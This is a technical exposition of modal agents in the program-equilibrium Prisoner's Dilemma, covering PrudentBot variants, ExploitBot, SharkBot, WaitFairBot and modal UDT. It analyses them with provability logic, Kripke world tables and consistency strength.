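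LaVictoire's wording of the matching rule also covers theories outside the sequence. A PrudentBot with cooperation theory S would cooperate with DefectBot only if S proved the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that this happens exactly when S is inconsistent. Proving that the program defects against DefectBot therefore amounts to proving that S is consistent.

So ZFC is not enough as a defection theory if the opponent uses ZFC as its cooperation theory, because ZFC can't prove its own consistency. The additional axioms in the 2013 suggestion state that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist, and assuming that one exists allows a proof that ZFC is consistent. With that axiom in its defection theory, a PrudentBot could cooperate with a FairBot that searches for proofs in ZFC.

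A PrudentBot with ZFC as its defection theory is also harder to predict. It defects against CooperateBot exactly when ZFC is consistent. No theory PA+n proves that it defects, since ZFC proves everything PA+n does and would then prove its own consistency. Each match between the original PrudentBot and a modal agent, by contrast, has an outcome that some PA+n proves.

The reply to the suggestion was that ZFC would be even better in practice but that modal formulas could not express it. Modal formulas can describe a search in PA+n only because PA+n is PA with one added sentence, which can be written with boxes.

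No single sentence of arithmetic can do the same for ZFC. Suppose adding a sentence σ to PA gave exactly ZFC's theorems about whole numbers. ZFC would then prove σ, so it could prove that all the axioms of PA together with σ are true, and therefore that this theory is consistent. This consistency statement is about whole numbers, so PA together with σ would also prove it, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

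Logicians get around this by adding a second box. Japaridze and de Jongh, in *The Logic of Provability*, describe a system in which □ means provability in PA and △ means provability in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Leaving out that axiom makes no difference here, because ZF and ZFC prove the same statements of arithmetic. With △, the rule for this PrudentBot is

[PrudentBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] and △[X(DefectBot) = D]

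Timothy Carlson worked out the logic of this pair of theories in 1986. The operators □ and △ each obey the rules of GL. Each theory can verify the other's proofs, so □A → △□A and △A → □△A hold. The remaining axiom, △(□A → A), means that for each sentence A, ZF proves that if PA proves A, then A is true.

Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving this about itself for every sentence, but ZF can prove it about PA. The consistency statements then follow one after another. Taking ⊥ for A gives △¬□⊥, so ZF proves that PA is consistent. Taking □⊥ for A gives △(□□⊥ → □⊥). Since ZF proves ¬□⊥, it also proves ¬□□⊥, which means that PA+1 is consistent.

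Carlson's logic is decidable, so a computer can test whether a formula with both boxes is a theorem. Designers can also use theories other than ZF. Japaridze and de Jongh report that any two sound theories have this logic if the stronger one proves, for each sentence, that if the weaker theory proves it, then it is true. A designer who adds inaccessible cardinals to the defection theory can therefore keep the same logic, provided the new axiom leaves the theory sound.

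## Whether two strengths can replace the test against DefectBot

PrudentBot's move depends partly on how its opponent would play against another program, DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues admit that defining agents by reference to other agents feels "a bit clunky", and a commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* calls the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked". A neater program would base its move only on its own match and still distinguish CooperateBot from FairBot, perhaps by using theories of two different strengths.

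### ExploitBot

The forum post *yet more modal combat* proposes a program with a weak theory W and a strong theory S. It follows these rules in order:

1. If W proves that the opponent cooperates with it, defect.
2. Otherwise, if S proves that the opponent cooperates with it, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

A commenter suggested the name ExploitBot. The idea is that even W can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, while proving that a more careful opponent cooperates should require S.

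The post raises a practical objection to testing opponents against DefectBot. If the players are physical computers, the opponent would have to consider a world where someone has replaced PrudentBot's code with DefectBot's, and it might decide that investigating the replacement is more important than the game. A commenter replied that no such replacement happens in the formal model, where PrudentBot only checks what the opponent does in a different match. The reply is correct for modal agents, because an opponent's moves against PrudentBot and against DefectBot are described by separate sentences of arithmetic. A program that needed only one of those sentences would still be simpler.

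Let ExploitBot(w,s) be the version with W = PA+w and S = PA+s. It needs s to be larger than w, because otherwise W proves everything S proves and the program always defects. The post's own example is ExploitBot(0,1), whose rule is

[ExploitBot(X) = C] ↔ ¬□[X(ExploitBot) = C] and □(¬□⊥ → [X(ExploitBot) = C])

The world table gives its moves:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
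| ExploitBot(0,1) against CooperateBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| ExploitBot(0,1) against DefectBot | D | C | D | D | D |
| ExploitBot(0,1) against a copy | D | C | C | C | C |

Against CooperateBot, the weak search succeeds at every world, so ExploitBot defects at every world. PA therefore proves that ExploitBot defects, but proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

In the match between copies, both of each program's searches succeed automatically at world 0. Each program defects when its weak search succeeds, so both play D there. That D makes the weak search fail at every later world. The strong search excludes world 0, so it succeeds at world 1, where it has nothing to check, and at every later world, where both programs play C in all the worlds it checks. The copies cooperate, and PA+1 proves it.

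ExploitBot is as safe as a FairBot that searches S, because it too cooperates only when S proves that the opponent does.

ExploitBot(0,1) even does better than PrudentBot against UnfairBot, which rewards provable defection. In this match, ExploitBot(0,1)'s row is D throughout and UnfairBot's is C throughout, so ExploitBot(0,1) gets 3. PrudentBot gets 1 against UnfairBot.

### Why FairBots defect against it

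According to the post, ExploitBot cooperates with "some fairbots". One commenter noticed that if W is PA, ExploitBot does not cooperate with a FairBot that searches PA. To prove that ExploitBot cooperates, the FairBot would have to prove that the weak search fails, and PA never proves that one of its own searches fails. Another commenter generalised this to any theory T, noting that a FairBot that searches T can cooperate with ExploitBot only if T proves that W is consistent. This commenter worried that losing cooperation with FairBots that use weaker theories meant going "too far with defecting against people who obviously cooperate".

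Both comments leave open the possibility that a FairBot with a stronger theory would do better. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so a FairBot over PA+1 meets the stated condition against ExploitBot(0,1). The table shows that it fails anyway:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot over PA against ExploitBot(0,1) | C | D | D | D | D |
| ExploitBot(0,1) against FairBot over PA | D | D | D | D | D |
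| FairBot over PA+1 against ExploitBot(0,1) | C | C | D | D | D |
| ExploitBot(0,1) against FairBot over PA+1 | D | D | D | D | D |

The FairBot over PA+1 plays C at worlds 0 and 1 because its search succeeds automatically. Those Cs make ExploitBot's weak search succeed at worlds 1 and 2, so ExploitBot plays D there. From world 2 on, ExploitBot's D at world 1 makes the FairBot's search fail, so the FairBot defects. A FairBot over PA+k plays C from world 0 to world k, but the match ends the same way.

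The reason is that a FairBot cooperates only after a search succeeds, and weak theories can confirm successful searches. Suppose a FairBot over T cooperated with ExploitBot. T would then contain a proof that ExploitBot cooperates. PA could check this proof and conclude that the FairBot cooperates, so ExploitBot's weak search would succeed and ExploitBot would defect. But if T is sound, the FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so the FairBot must defect. ExploitBot then defects too, since S has no proof that the FairBot cooperates.

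Making W weaker than PA doesn't help. The post also suggests an intuitionistic version of Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction axioms and no general rule that every statement is either true or false. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation that needs neither, so this theory can also confirm that a FairBot's search succeeded. The post points out that if W proves nothing at all, ExploitBot becomes a FairBot. It then cooperates with other FairBots, but it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which it was supposed to exploit. (The post's other variant, which uses a short and a long search in the same theory, is a different case because a short search can miss a long proof.)

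How easily a theory can prove that a program cooperates is a poor guide to whether the cooperation is conditional. FairBot's cooperation depends on its opponent, but it is easy to prove when it happens. By contrast, a program that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent will cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot, but PA can't prove that it does. ExploitBot(0,1) treats this program as a careful opponent and cooperates, getting 2, while PrudentBot defects and gets 3.

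### ExploitBots with different weak theories

The post's author also argues that two ExploitBots will cooperate even if their designers chose different theories. The argument assumes that all four theories are sound and goes as follows:

1. If either program's weak search succeeded, that program would defect while its opponent cooperated. The opponent would get the sucker's payoff, which is impossible.
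2. So both weak searches fail.
3. If each program's strong theory can prove that the other program's weak search fails, the match becomes one between two FairBots that use the strong theories.
4. The two programs therefore cooperate.

The author notes that some technical work remains on when the condition in step 3 holds, but expects it to hold for "most sensible choices of proof system". It holds when the weak theories are the same. Two ExploitBots with weak theory PA+w both play D at worlds 0 to w and C at every later world, as long as both their strong theories are stronger than PA+w.

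When the weak theories differ, the condition always fails. Here is ExploitBot(0,2) against ExploitBot(1,2):

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBot(0,2) against ExploitBot(1,2) | D | C | C | D | D | D |
| ExploitBot(1,2) against ExploitBot(0,2) | D | D | D | D | D | D |

ExploitBot(1,2) plays D at worlds 0 and 1 because its weak search succeeds there automatically. The weak search of its opponent, ExploitBot(0,2), is in PA and succeeds only at world 0, so ExploitBot(0,2) begins to cooperate at world 1. At world 2, the weak search of ExploitBot(1,2) finds the C from world 1 and succeeds, so ExploitBot(1,2) plays D. At world 3, ExploitBot(0,2) finds this D and plays D from then on. ExploitBot(1,2) also plays D at world 3, because its weak search still finds only Cs. From world 4 on, both of its searches fail.

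The gap is between steps 2 and 3. Both weak searches do fail, but one of the strong theories can't prove it. In this match, PA+2 would have to prove that PA+1 has no proof that ExploitBot(0,2) cooperates. By the table, that claim is false at worlds 0 to 3, so proving it requires PA+4.

Giving ExploitBot(0,2) a stronger S doesn't close the gap, because the program then plays C in more worlds. With S = PA+100, it plays C in worlds 1 through 100, and the proof then requires PA+102.

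This happens for any two weak theories in the sequence. Let A be the ExploitBot with the weaker of the two, W, and let S be A's strong theory. Let B be the other ExploitBot, with weak theory W′.

1. A cooperates only if S proves that B cooperates. B cooperates only if W′ does not prove that A cooperates, so S would have to prove that W′ has no such proof.
2. W′ proves that A's weak search fails. If W proved that B cooperates, W would also prove that W′ is consistent, and therefore that W itself is. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, W would then be inconsistent, but W′ proves that W is consistent.
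3. An inconsistent S would prove everything, so A's strong search would succeed. Together with step 2, this means W′ proves that if S is inconsistent, A cooperates.
4. If S really were inconsistent, W′ could confirm it by checking the proof of a contradiction. W′ would then prove that A cooperates.
5. So if S proved that W′ has no proof of A's cooperation, S could conclude that S is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules this out.

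A therefore defects, and B defects because its strong theory is sound. Designers of ExploitBots can choose their strong theories freely but must agree in advance on exactly the same weak theory. PrudentBots are more flexible, since Prudent(0,100) and Prudent(99,1000) cooperate even though their cooperation theories differ greatly in strength.

### Why a program has to ask about another match

ExploitBot is a modal agent of rank 0, so it consults only the opponent's move against itself. Barasz and colleagues proved that no rank 0 agent can do what PrudentBot does. Their Theorem 4.10 states that if PA proves that a rank 0 agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot.

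The proof depends on how little information such an agent has. A rank 0 agent X has a rule of the form

[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C])

where φ is a formula that mentions the opponent's move only inside boxes. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Suppose PA also proves that some other opponent Z cooperates with X. PA then proves that the two opponents' moves against X are equivalent. Replacing a sentence inside φ with a provably equivalent one doesn't change what φ is provably equivalent to, so PA proves that X makes the same move against Z as against CooperateBot.

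If FairBot cooperates with X, it has found a PA proof that X cooperates. PA can check that proof, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X. By the argument above, X treats FairBot and CooperateBot alike. Since X cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

The same proof covers a FairBot that searches PA+k:

1. Suppose X and the FairBot over PA+k cooperate with each other. Then PA+k proves that X cooperates with the FairBot.
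2. PA can check this proof, even though it uses axioms that PA lacks. PA therefore proves that the FairBot cooperates with X.
3. So PA proves that X makes the same move against the FairBot as against CooperateBot.
4. X cooperates with the FairBot. If PA is sound, X therefore cooperates with CooperateBot.

The argument also applies to PrudentBot, which likewise cooperates only after its proof searches succeed. A rank 0 agent that exploits CooperateBot can cooperate only with opponents whose cooperation PA can't prove. Copies of ExploitBot(0,1) meet this condition because they defect at world 0, which prevents PA from proving that they cooperate. But this also makes every FairBot over PA defect against them.

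The theorem still applies if the program reasons about its own move as well as its opponent's. Barasz and colleagues show in their Theorem 4.6 that if both moves appear only inside boxes, the fixed point theorem can eliminate the program's references to its own move, leaving an ordinary agent of the same rank.

### Payor's lemma and hypothetical defection

Several people have tried to build a better PrudentBot from a program that does reason about its own move. Their starting point is a result that Critch credits to James Payor in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*. Payor's lemma states that

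if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x

The proof takes six lines:

1. PA proves x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. PA therefore proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. PA proves □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give □x → x.
5. Since PA proves line 4, it also proves □(□x → x).
6. Lines 3 and 5 give x.

Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so Payor's lemma assumes at least as much as Löb's theorem does. But its proof doesn't need the special self-referential sentence that the usual proof of Löb's theorem constructs. Critch estimates that proving group cooperation this way takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first proves Löb's theorem. According to the wiki page *Payor's Lemma*, the lemma is also interesting because it may extend to probabilistic reasoning in a way that Löb's theorem does not.

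To see how the lemma produces cooperation, let x be the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates". Suppose each member cooperates when PA proves □x → x. Then PA proves that if □(□x → x) holds, every member cooperates. This is the lemma's assumption, so PA proves x.

In the two-player case, P means "this program cooperates" and Q means "its opponent cooperates". The Payor-style FairBot has the rule P ↔ □(□P → Q), which gives the same program as the usual FairBot. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes the rule as a simulation, in which the program assumes there is a proof that it cooperates and checks whether the opponent would cooperate too.

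In the comments, the author extended this idea to a PrudentBot. The program would run another simulation that assumes a proof that it defects. It would cooperate only if the opponent cooperates in one simulation and defects in the other:

P ↔ □(□P → Q) and □(□¬P → ¬Q)

This seems to capture what PrudentBot's test is for. The rule checks whether the opponent would punish this program for defecting, which is what matters, and it does so without mentioning DefectBot.

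However, the program defects against every opponent. If it passed both tests, PA would prove that the opponent cooperates if □P holds and defects if □¬P holds. The opponent can't do both, so PA would prove that □P and □¬P are not both true. But both would be true if PA were inconsistent, because an inconsistent PA proves every statement. PA would therefore have proved its own consistency, which a consistent PA can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So at least one test always fails, even when the opponent is a copy of the program.

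The post's author found the problem in the match between FairBot and DefectBot, where proving that FairBot defects requires assuming consistency. The proposed PrudentBot would have to prove the same thing about FairBot inside its own simulation, where assuming consistency in the real world doesn't help. The author said this seemed "fatal" to the proposal and gave them some intuition for why the original PrudentBot has to check something in PA+1.

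Suppose we add the missing assumption by using PA+1 for the defection test:

P ↔ □(□P → Q) and □(¬□⊥ → (□¬P → ¬Q))

The program no longer defects against everyone, but its defection test is useless. The program cooperates at world 0 because both tests succeed automatically there. PA therefore can't prove that the program defects, and PA+1 can prove that PA has no such proof. In PA+1, the assumption □¬P is false, so "if □¬P, the opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does. Every opponent passes the test, including CooperateBot, so the program is just FairBot again.

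Theorems 4.6 and 4.10 show that moving the consistency assumptions elsewhere in the rule can't fix this. If a program's rule mentions only the moves in its own match, and the program cooperates with FairBot, it will also cooperate with CooperateBot. PrudentBot avoids this because its rule tests how the opponent plays against DefectBot, and PA can prove that DefectBot defects. The rule therefore doesn't need to suppose there is a proof that PrudentBot itself defects.

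### SharkBot

Another commenter on the same post proposed SharkBot, which replaces the defection test with a weaker condition. SharkBot requires only that it be possible that its provable defection would lead the opponent to defect. In provability logic, "possibly A", written ◊A, means that PA does not prove ¬A. This gives the rule

P ↔ □(□P → Q) and ◊(□¬P → ¬Q)

The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with itself and FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. A reply warned that treating "possible" as "not provably false" might not preserve the intended meaning. The table confirms this:

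| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharkBot against CooperateBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| SharkBot against a copy | D | D | D | D | D |
| SharkBot against FairBot | D | D | C | C | C |
| FairBot against SharkBot | C | D | D | D | D |

World 0 has no worlds below it, so nothing counts as possible there and SharkBot plays D against everyone. When SharkBot plays a copy of itself, this D makes the cooperation test fail at every later world, so both programs defect.

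The match with FairBot is worse, because SharkBot cooperates while FairBot defects. SharkBot's cooperation test requires a proof that the opponent cooperates if PA proves that SharkBot does. FairBot passes because it is programmed to do this. SharkBot's possibility condition also holds from world 2 on, because FairBot defects at world 1. SharkBot therefore cooperates, but PA can't prove that it does, so FairBot defects.

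The Payor-style FairBot uses the same cooperation test safely because it cooperates as soon as the test succeeds. PA can therefore prove that it cooperates, which makes □P true, and the tested conditional then guarantees that the opponent cooperates too. SharkBot's cooperation also depends on a search failing, which PA can't prove. □P is therefore false, so the conditional can hold even if the opponent defects.

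With Critch's payoffs, the programs score as follows:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | A copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **ExploitBot(0,1)** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Payor-style PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **SharkBot** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After working through these problems, the Payor-style PrudentBot's creator decided to stop writing down modal agents directly, and now favours starting from an algorithm with two parts. A "quant" searches for proofs about what each available action would lead to, and a "manager" chooses an action based on the quant's report. This design also needs a consistency assumption, since an inconsistent theory would let the quant report anything.

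### Test opponents other than DefectBot

Theorem 4.10 shows that PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against some other program, but that program doesn't have to be DefectBot. In the discussion of SharkBot, the person who replied suggested that PrudentBot could instead require that the opponent "doesn't cooperate with every bot". Modal formulas can't express this directly because they can't refer to all programs at once. Barasz and colleagues list agents that can do so as an open problem.

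A designer can get part of the way by choosing a different test opponent. UnfairBot works, for example:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against UnfairBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| UnfairBot against FairBot | C | D | D | D | D |

FairBot's row is D from world 2 on, so PA+2 proves that FairBot defects against UnfairBot. A PrudentBot could search PA for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+2 for a proof that the opponent defects against UnfairBot. FairBot passes the UnfairBot test at every world, so FairBot and this PrudentBot cooperate with each other. CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with UnfairBot.

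This variant plays C, C, D, D against UnfairBot, just as FairBot does, so it passes its own test and cooperates with its copies. The original PrudentBot plays the same sequence against UnfairBot, and the variant defects against DefectBot from world 1 on, so the two programs cooperate with each other. The variant therefore matches PrudentBot's scores against all the opponents in the payoff table, but it needs PA+2 where PrudentBot needs only PA+1. Testing against DefectBot requires a weaker proof system because DefectBot's defection is written into its code, while UnfairBot defects against FairBot only because a proof search fails.

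## How far up the tower is enough

Adding another consistency axiom is easy, but no theory in the sequence lets a FairBot recognise every program willing to cooperate. For each theory, there is a modal agent that defects against a FairBot using that theory but would cooperate with a FairBot using a stronger one.

### A FairBot that waits

Barasz and colleagues define a family of such agents, one for each whole number K. WaitFairBot(K) cooperates exactly when PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with it. For K = 1, the rule is

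[WaitFairBot(1)(X) = C] ↔ ¬□□⊥ and □(¬□⊥ → [X(WaitFairBot(1)) = C])

The second condition is the rule of a FairBot over PA+1. The first condition is true, but it still matters because an opponent can't prove that WaitFairBot(1) cooperates without also proving that PA+1 is consistent.

In the world table, the first condition is false at worlds 0 and 1, so WaitFairBot(1) plays D there against everyone. From world 2 on, it plays C as long as its opponent has played C at every world from 1 up. Here is how it does against three FairBots:

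| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot over PA against WaitFairBot(1) | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot(1) against FairBot over PA | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot over PA+1 against WaitFairBot(1) | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot(1) against FairBot over PA+1 | D | D | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot over PA+2 against WaitFairBot(1) | C | C | C | C | C | C |
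| WaitFairBot(1) against FairBot over PA+2 | D | D | C | C | C | C |

The FairBot over PA finds WaitFairBot(1)'s D at world 0 and starts defecting at world 1. The FairBot over PA+1 ignores world 0 but finds the D at world 1, so it starts defecting at world 2, just as WaitFairBot(1) begins to cooperate. Only the FairBot over PA+2 ignores both early Ds. It is still cooperating automatically at world 2, and from then on each program finds only Cs.

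In general, the FairBot over PA+j cooperates with WaitFairBot(K) exactly when j is at least K + 1. PA+K isn't enough because a proof in PA+K that WaitFairBot(K) cooperates would also prove that PA+K is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA+K can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

A designer would have little reason to submit a WaitFairBot. It defects against its own copies, because each copy's early Ds make the other's search fail, and WaitFairBots with different values of K don't cooperate with each other either. But it can't be exploited, and it cooperates with any FairBot that has a strong enough theory, so a FairBot whose theory is too weak gets 1 against it instead of 2.

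### What a stronger cooperation theory buys

PrudentBots have the same difficulty. WaitFairBot(K) plays D against DefectBot at every world, so it passes every PrudentBot's defection test. Prudent(m,n) therefore treats it as the FairBot over PA+m would, and the two cooperate exactly when m is at least K + 1, however strong the defection theory is.

Raising the cooperation theory does have a benefit. Prudent(0,100) defects against WaitFairBot(0) and WaitFairBot(1), while Prudent(2,100) cooperates with both. But by the matching rule, Prudent(2,100) cooperates only with PrudentBots whose defection theory is at least PA+3, so it doesn't cooperate with the original PrudentBot or any other that uses PA+1 or PA+2 to test for defection. Designers are much more likely to submit one of those than a WaitFairBot, so PA is still the better choice for the cooperation theory.

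Modal agents cannot avoid this trade-off, even by combining searches in several theories. The following argument shows that no modal agent can reach mutual cooperation with both the original PrudentBot and a WaitFairBot.

### Why every modal agent misses some cooperators

Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot(K) once K is large enough. They only sketch the proof in a footnote because the full version made that part of the paper too long, but the proof is short if we use the world table.

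Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. For some n, PA+n proves the outcome of that match, so X's row against DefectBot is D from world n on. Let K be any number that is at least n.

1. WaitFairBot(K) plays D against every opponent at worlds 0 to K, because its first condition is false there. At these worlds it plays exactly like DefectBot.
2. X's move at a given world depends only on the opponent's moves at lower worlds, against X itself and against the simpler agents in X's definition. At worlds 0 to K + 1, X therefore plays the same moves against WaitFairBot(K) as against DefectBot.
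3. X has settled on defecting against DefectBot by world K, so it also plays D against WaitFairBot(K) at world K.
4. From world K + 1 on, WaitFairBot(K) cooperates only if X has played C at every world from K up. X played D at world K, so WaitFairBot(K) plays D at every later world.

WaitFairBot(K) therefore defects. If X is unexploitable, X defects too and both get 1.

The footnote's intended conclusion is slightly stronger, that X itself always defects for large K, but this is false for some exploitable agents. Suppose X defects exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. X defects against DefectBot, but WaitFairBot(K) cooperates with CooperateBot, so X cooperates with WaitFairBot(K) and gets the sucker's payoff. The claim in the main text still holds because the two programs don't both cooperate.

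The trade-off with PrudentBot also follows from step 2. If WaitFairBot(K) cooperates with X, then X plays C against it at every world from K up, including K + 1. By step 2, X also plays C against DefectBot at world K + 1. Since K + 1 is at least 1, PA+1 does not prove that X defects against DefectBot, so the original PrudentBot defects against X.

Any modal agent that cooperates with every WaitFairBot also cooperates with DefectBot, as CooperateBot does. An unexploitable modal agent therefore fails to cooperate with some WaitFairBots, no matter which theories it uses in its proof search.

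Using set theory would raise the limit. ZFC proves that PA+K is consistent for every K, so a FairBot over ZFC can prove that WaitFairBot's first condition holds. The match then reduces to one between two FairBots, which cooperate by Löb's theorem. But someone could write a WaitFairBot for ZFC, which cooperates exactly when ZFC is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. The FairBot over ZFC can't prove that this program cooperates, because ZFC would then prove its own consistency. The same construction works against any consistent theory that contains PA and has axioms a machine can recognise.

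### Cooperating with programs that cannot be predicted

Since every theory misses some cooperators, a designer might consider having the program cooperate with opponents it can't predict. In the 2013 discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, one participant suggested that in some competitions it might be better to cooperate by default with very long programs when the proof search fails. Another objected that this would invite obfuscation, because someone could write a program that reliably defects but looks so complex that nobody can prove anything about it.

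A later reply made the objection precise with two agents, WaitFairBot and WaitDefectBot. For any modal agent, the two can wait long enough that the agent can't tell them apart, even though it should cooperate with one and defect against the other. Cooperating with undecidable opponents would therefore only encourage designers to write undecidable programs that defect.

The 2014 paper defines only WaitFairBot, but we can define WaitDefectBot(K) as a program that cooperates exactly when PA+K is consistent and PA+(K+1) is inconsistent. PA+(K+1) is consistent, so the program always defects. But its row is C at world K + 1, so no theory below PA+(K+2) in the sequence proves that it defects.

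Now consider a lenient FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, defects if PA instead proves that the opponent defects, and cooperates if PA proves neither:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient FairBot against WaitDefectBot(1) | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| WaitDefectBot(1) against lenient FairBot | D | D | C | D | D | D |
| Lenient FairBot against WaitFairBot(1) | C | D | D | D | D | D |
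| WaitFairBot(1) against lenient FairBot | D | D | D | D | D | D |

WaitDefectBot(1)'s single C at world 2 prevents PA from proving that it defects. The lenient FairBot therefore cooperates and gets 0, while WaitDefectBot(1) gets 3.

The lenient FairBot doesn't even get WaitFairBot(1) to cooperate. It plays D at world 1, when WaitFairBot(1) still looks like DefectBot, and WaitFairBot(1) responds by defecting at every later world. Some WaitFairBot(K) had to defect against the lenient FairBot, because the lenient FairBot is a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. Searching for proofs in a stronger theory would only move both problems to larger values of K.

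A program that defects by default can still cooperate with much more powerful programs, such as the FairBot variant that searches stronger and stronger theories. The participant who described that variant summed up the rule as defecting against programs that won't let you work out how they will respond to you.

### A single agent and its predictor

The same questions about strength come up in decision problems with no opponent. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a proposal that an agent should choose the policy that works out best overall, taking into account anything that predicts or copies its decision procedure. Modal UDT is a version in which the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering.

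A decision problem is fair if its outcome depends only on which action the agent takes. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that modal UDT does at least as well on fair problems as any other modal decision theory, provided modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the other theory would take and what outcome would result. A comment on the post adds that one sufficiently strong consistency axiom is enough for any given problem.

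For some n, PA+n settles every claim about which action leads to which outcome, so it proves that the best action leads to the best outcome. Modal UDT over PA+n considers the best outcome first, so it finds either this proof or another proof that an action leads to that outcome, and takes the action. Since PA+n is sound, the agent gets the best outcome.

The required n depends on the problem. For any fixed n, there is a fair problem that computes what modal UDT over PA+n would choose and gives the best outcome only to agents that choose something else. A stronger version can solve this problem, but it will fail at a similar one based on its own choice.

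If the outcome also depends on a prediction of the agent's action, the problem is not fair in this sense, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The forum post *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* examines this case for a version of modal UDT that moves one theory up the tower each time a search fails, so that later searches can prove that earlier ones failed. Patrick LaVictoire had conjectured that a predictor using a theory well above those of all the agent's searches would predict the agent correctly, at least in simple environments, and that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction.

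Both parts are false. In the environment that refutes the first part, the agent chooses between two actions, α and β. It gets 5 if it takes β. If it takes α, it gets 10 if PA+100 proves that it takes β, and 0 otherwise. PA+100 is sound, so it can't prove that an agent takes β when the agent takes α. Any agent that takes α therefore gets 0, so β is the right choice.

The agent makes these searches in order and acts on the first that succeeds:

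1. PA proves that taking α pays 10.
2. PA+1 proves that taking β pays 10.
3. PA+2 proves that taking α pays 5.
4. PA+3 proves that taking β pays 5.

The first three fail and the fourth succeeds, so the agent takes β. The world table shows why PA+100 doesn't prove this:

| World | 0 to 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA+100 proves that the agent takes β | true | false | false | false | false |
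| Agent's action | α | α | β | β | β |
| Payoff | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At worlds 0 to 100, the prediction holds automatically, so α yields 10. The agent's first search therefore succeeds at every world up to 101, and the agent takes α. At world 101, the prediction fails because the agent took α at world 100. α therefore yields 0 there, and the first search fails from world 102 on. The second search succeeds at world 102 only because the agent hasn't yet taken β at any world the search checks. Once β has yielded 5, the fourth search succeeds instead.

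PA+102 proves that the agent takes β, although the agent searches only much weaker theories. But a designer can't fix the predictor by giving it PA+102, because the payoffs depend on what the predictor proves. The agent would then take α for two more worlds, and proving that it takes β would require PA+104.

The environment that refutes the second part swaps the payoffs of 10 and 0, so that α yields 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes β. The agent can't prove in PA that α yields 10, because this would require proving that a search in PA+100 fails. It therefore takes β and gets 5, while an agent that always takes α would get 10. The predictor is right this time, since even PA+3 proves that the agent takes β.

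The post suggests a predictor that uses PA together with all true arithmetical statements up to some level of complexity. No machine could list the axioms of such a theory, so the suggestion would not help anyone writing an actual program.

Suppose an agent has N possible actions and faces a separate problem for each one, in which it is rewarded exactly when PA+M proves that it takes that action. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* conjectures that one decision theory can win at all N problems if and only if M is at least N − 1. With two actions, this would require at least PA+1.

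The world table refutes the conjecture. At worlds 0 to M, the required proof exists automatically in every problem, so every problem gives the reward. A modal decision theory bases its action on the outcomes at lower worlds, so at world M it takes the same action in every problem. But for PA+M to prove that the agent takes a given action, the agent must take it at every world from M up. The agent can therefore win at only one of the problems, however large M is.

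For the same reason, no modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate, even if those two opponents search for proofs in PA+M instead of PA. With a stronger theory, the opponents start to differ at a later world, but by then the agent has already lost the cooperation of one of them.

### TrollBot and JustBot

WaitFairBot(K) defeats a FairBot because it is too hard to predict, and a stronger theory solves this problem for that value of K. Other opponents are easy to predict but still prevent an unexploitable program from getting its best possible payoff.

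TrollBot cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot, and defects otherwise. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 against TrollBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against it and PrudentBot gets 1. TrollBot also defects against every other unexploitable program, whatever theories that program uses, because an unexploitable program must defect against DefectBot.

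Barasz and colleagues point out that a similar opponent exists for any two modal agents X and Y that treat some modal agent W differently. This opponent is a modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects. Some PA+n proves that X cooperates with W, so a program that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W will cooperate with X and defect against Y. If X defects against W and Y cooperates, the program can look for a proof of defection instead. Here a stronger theory helps the opponent detect whichever behaviour its designer wants to punish.

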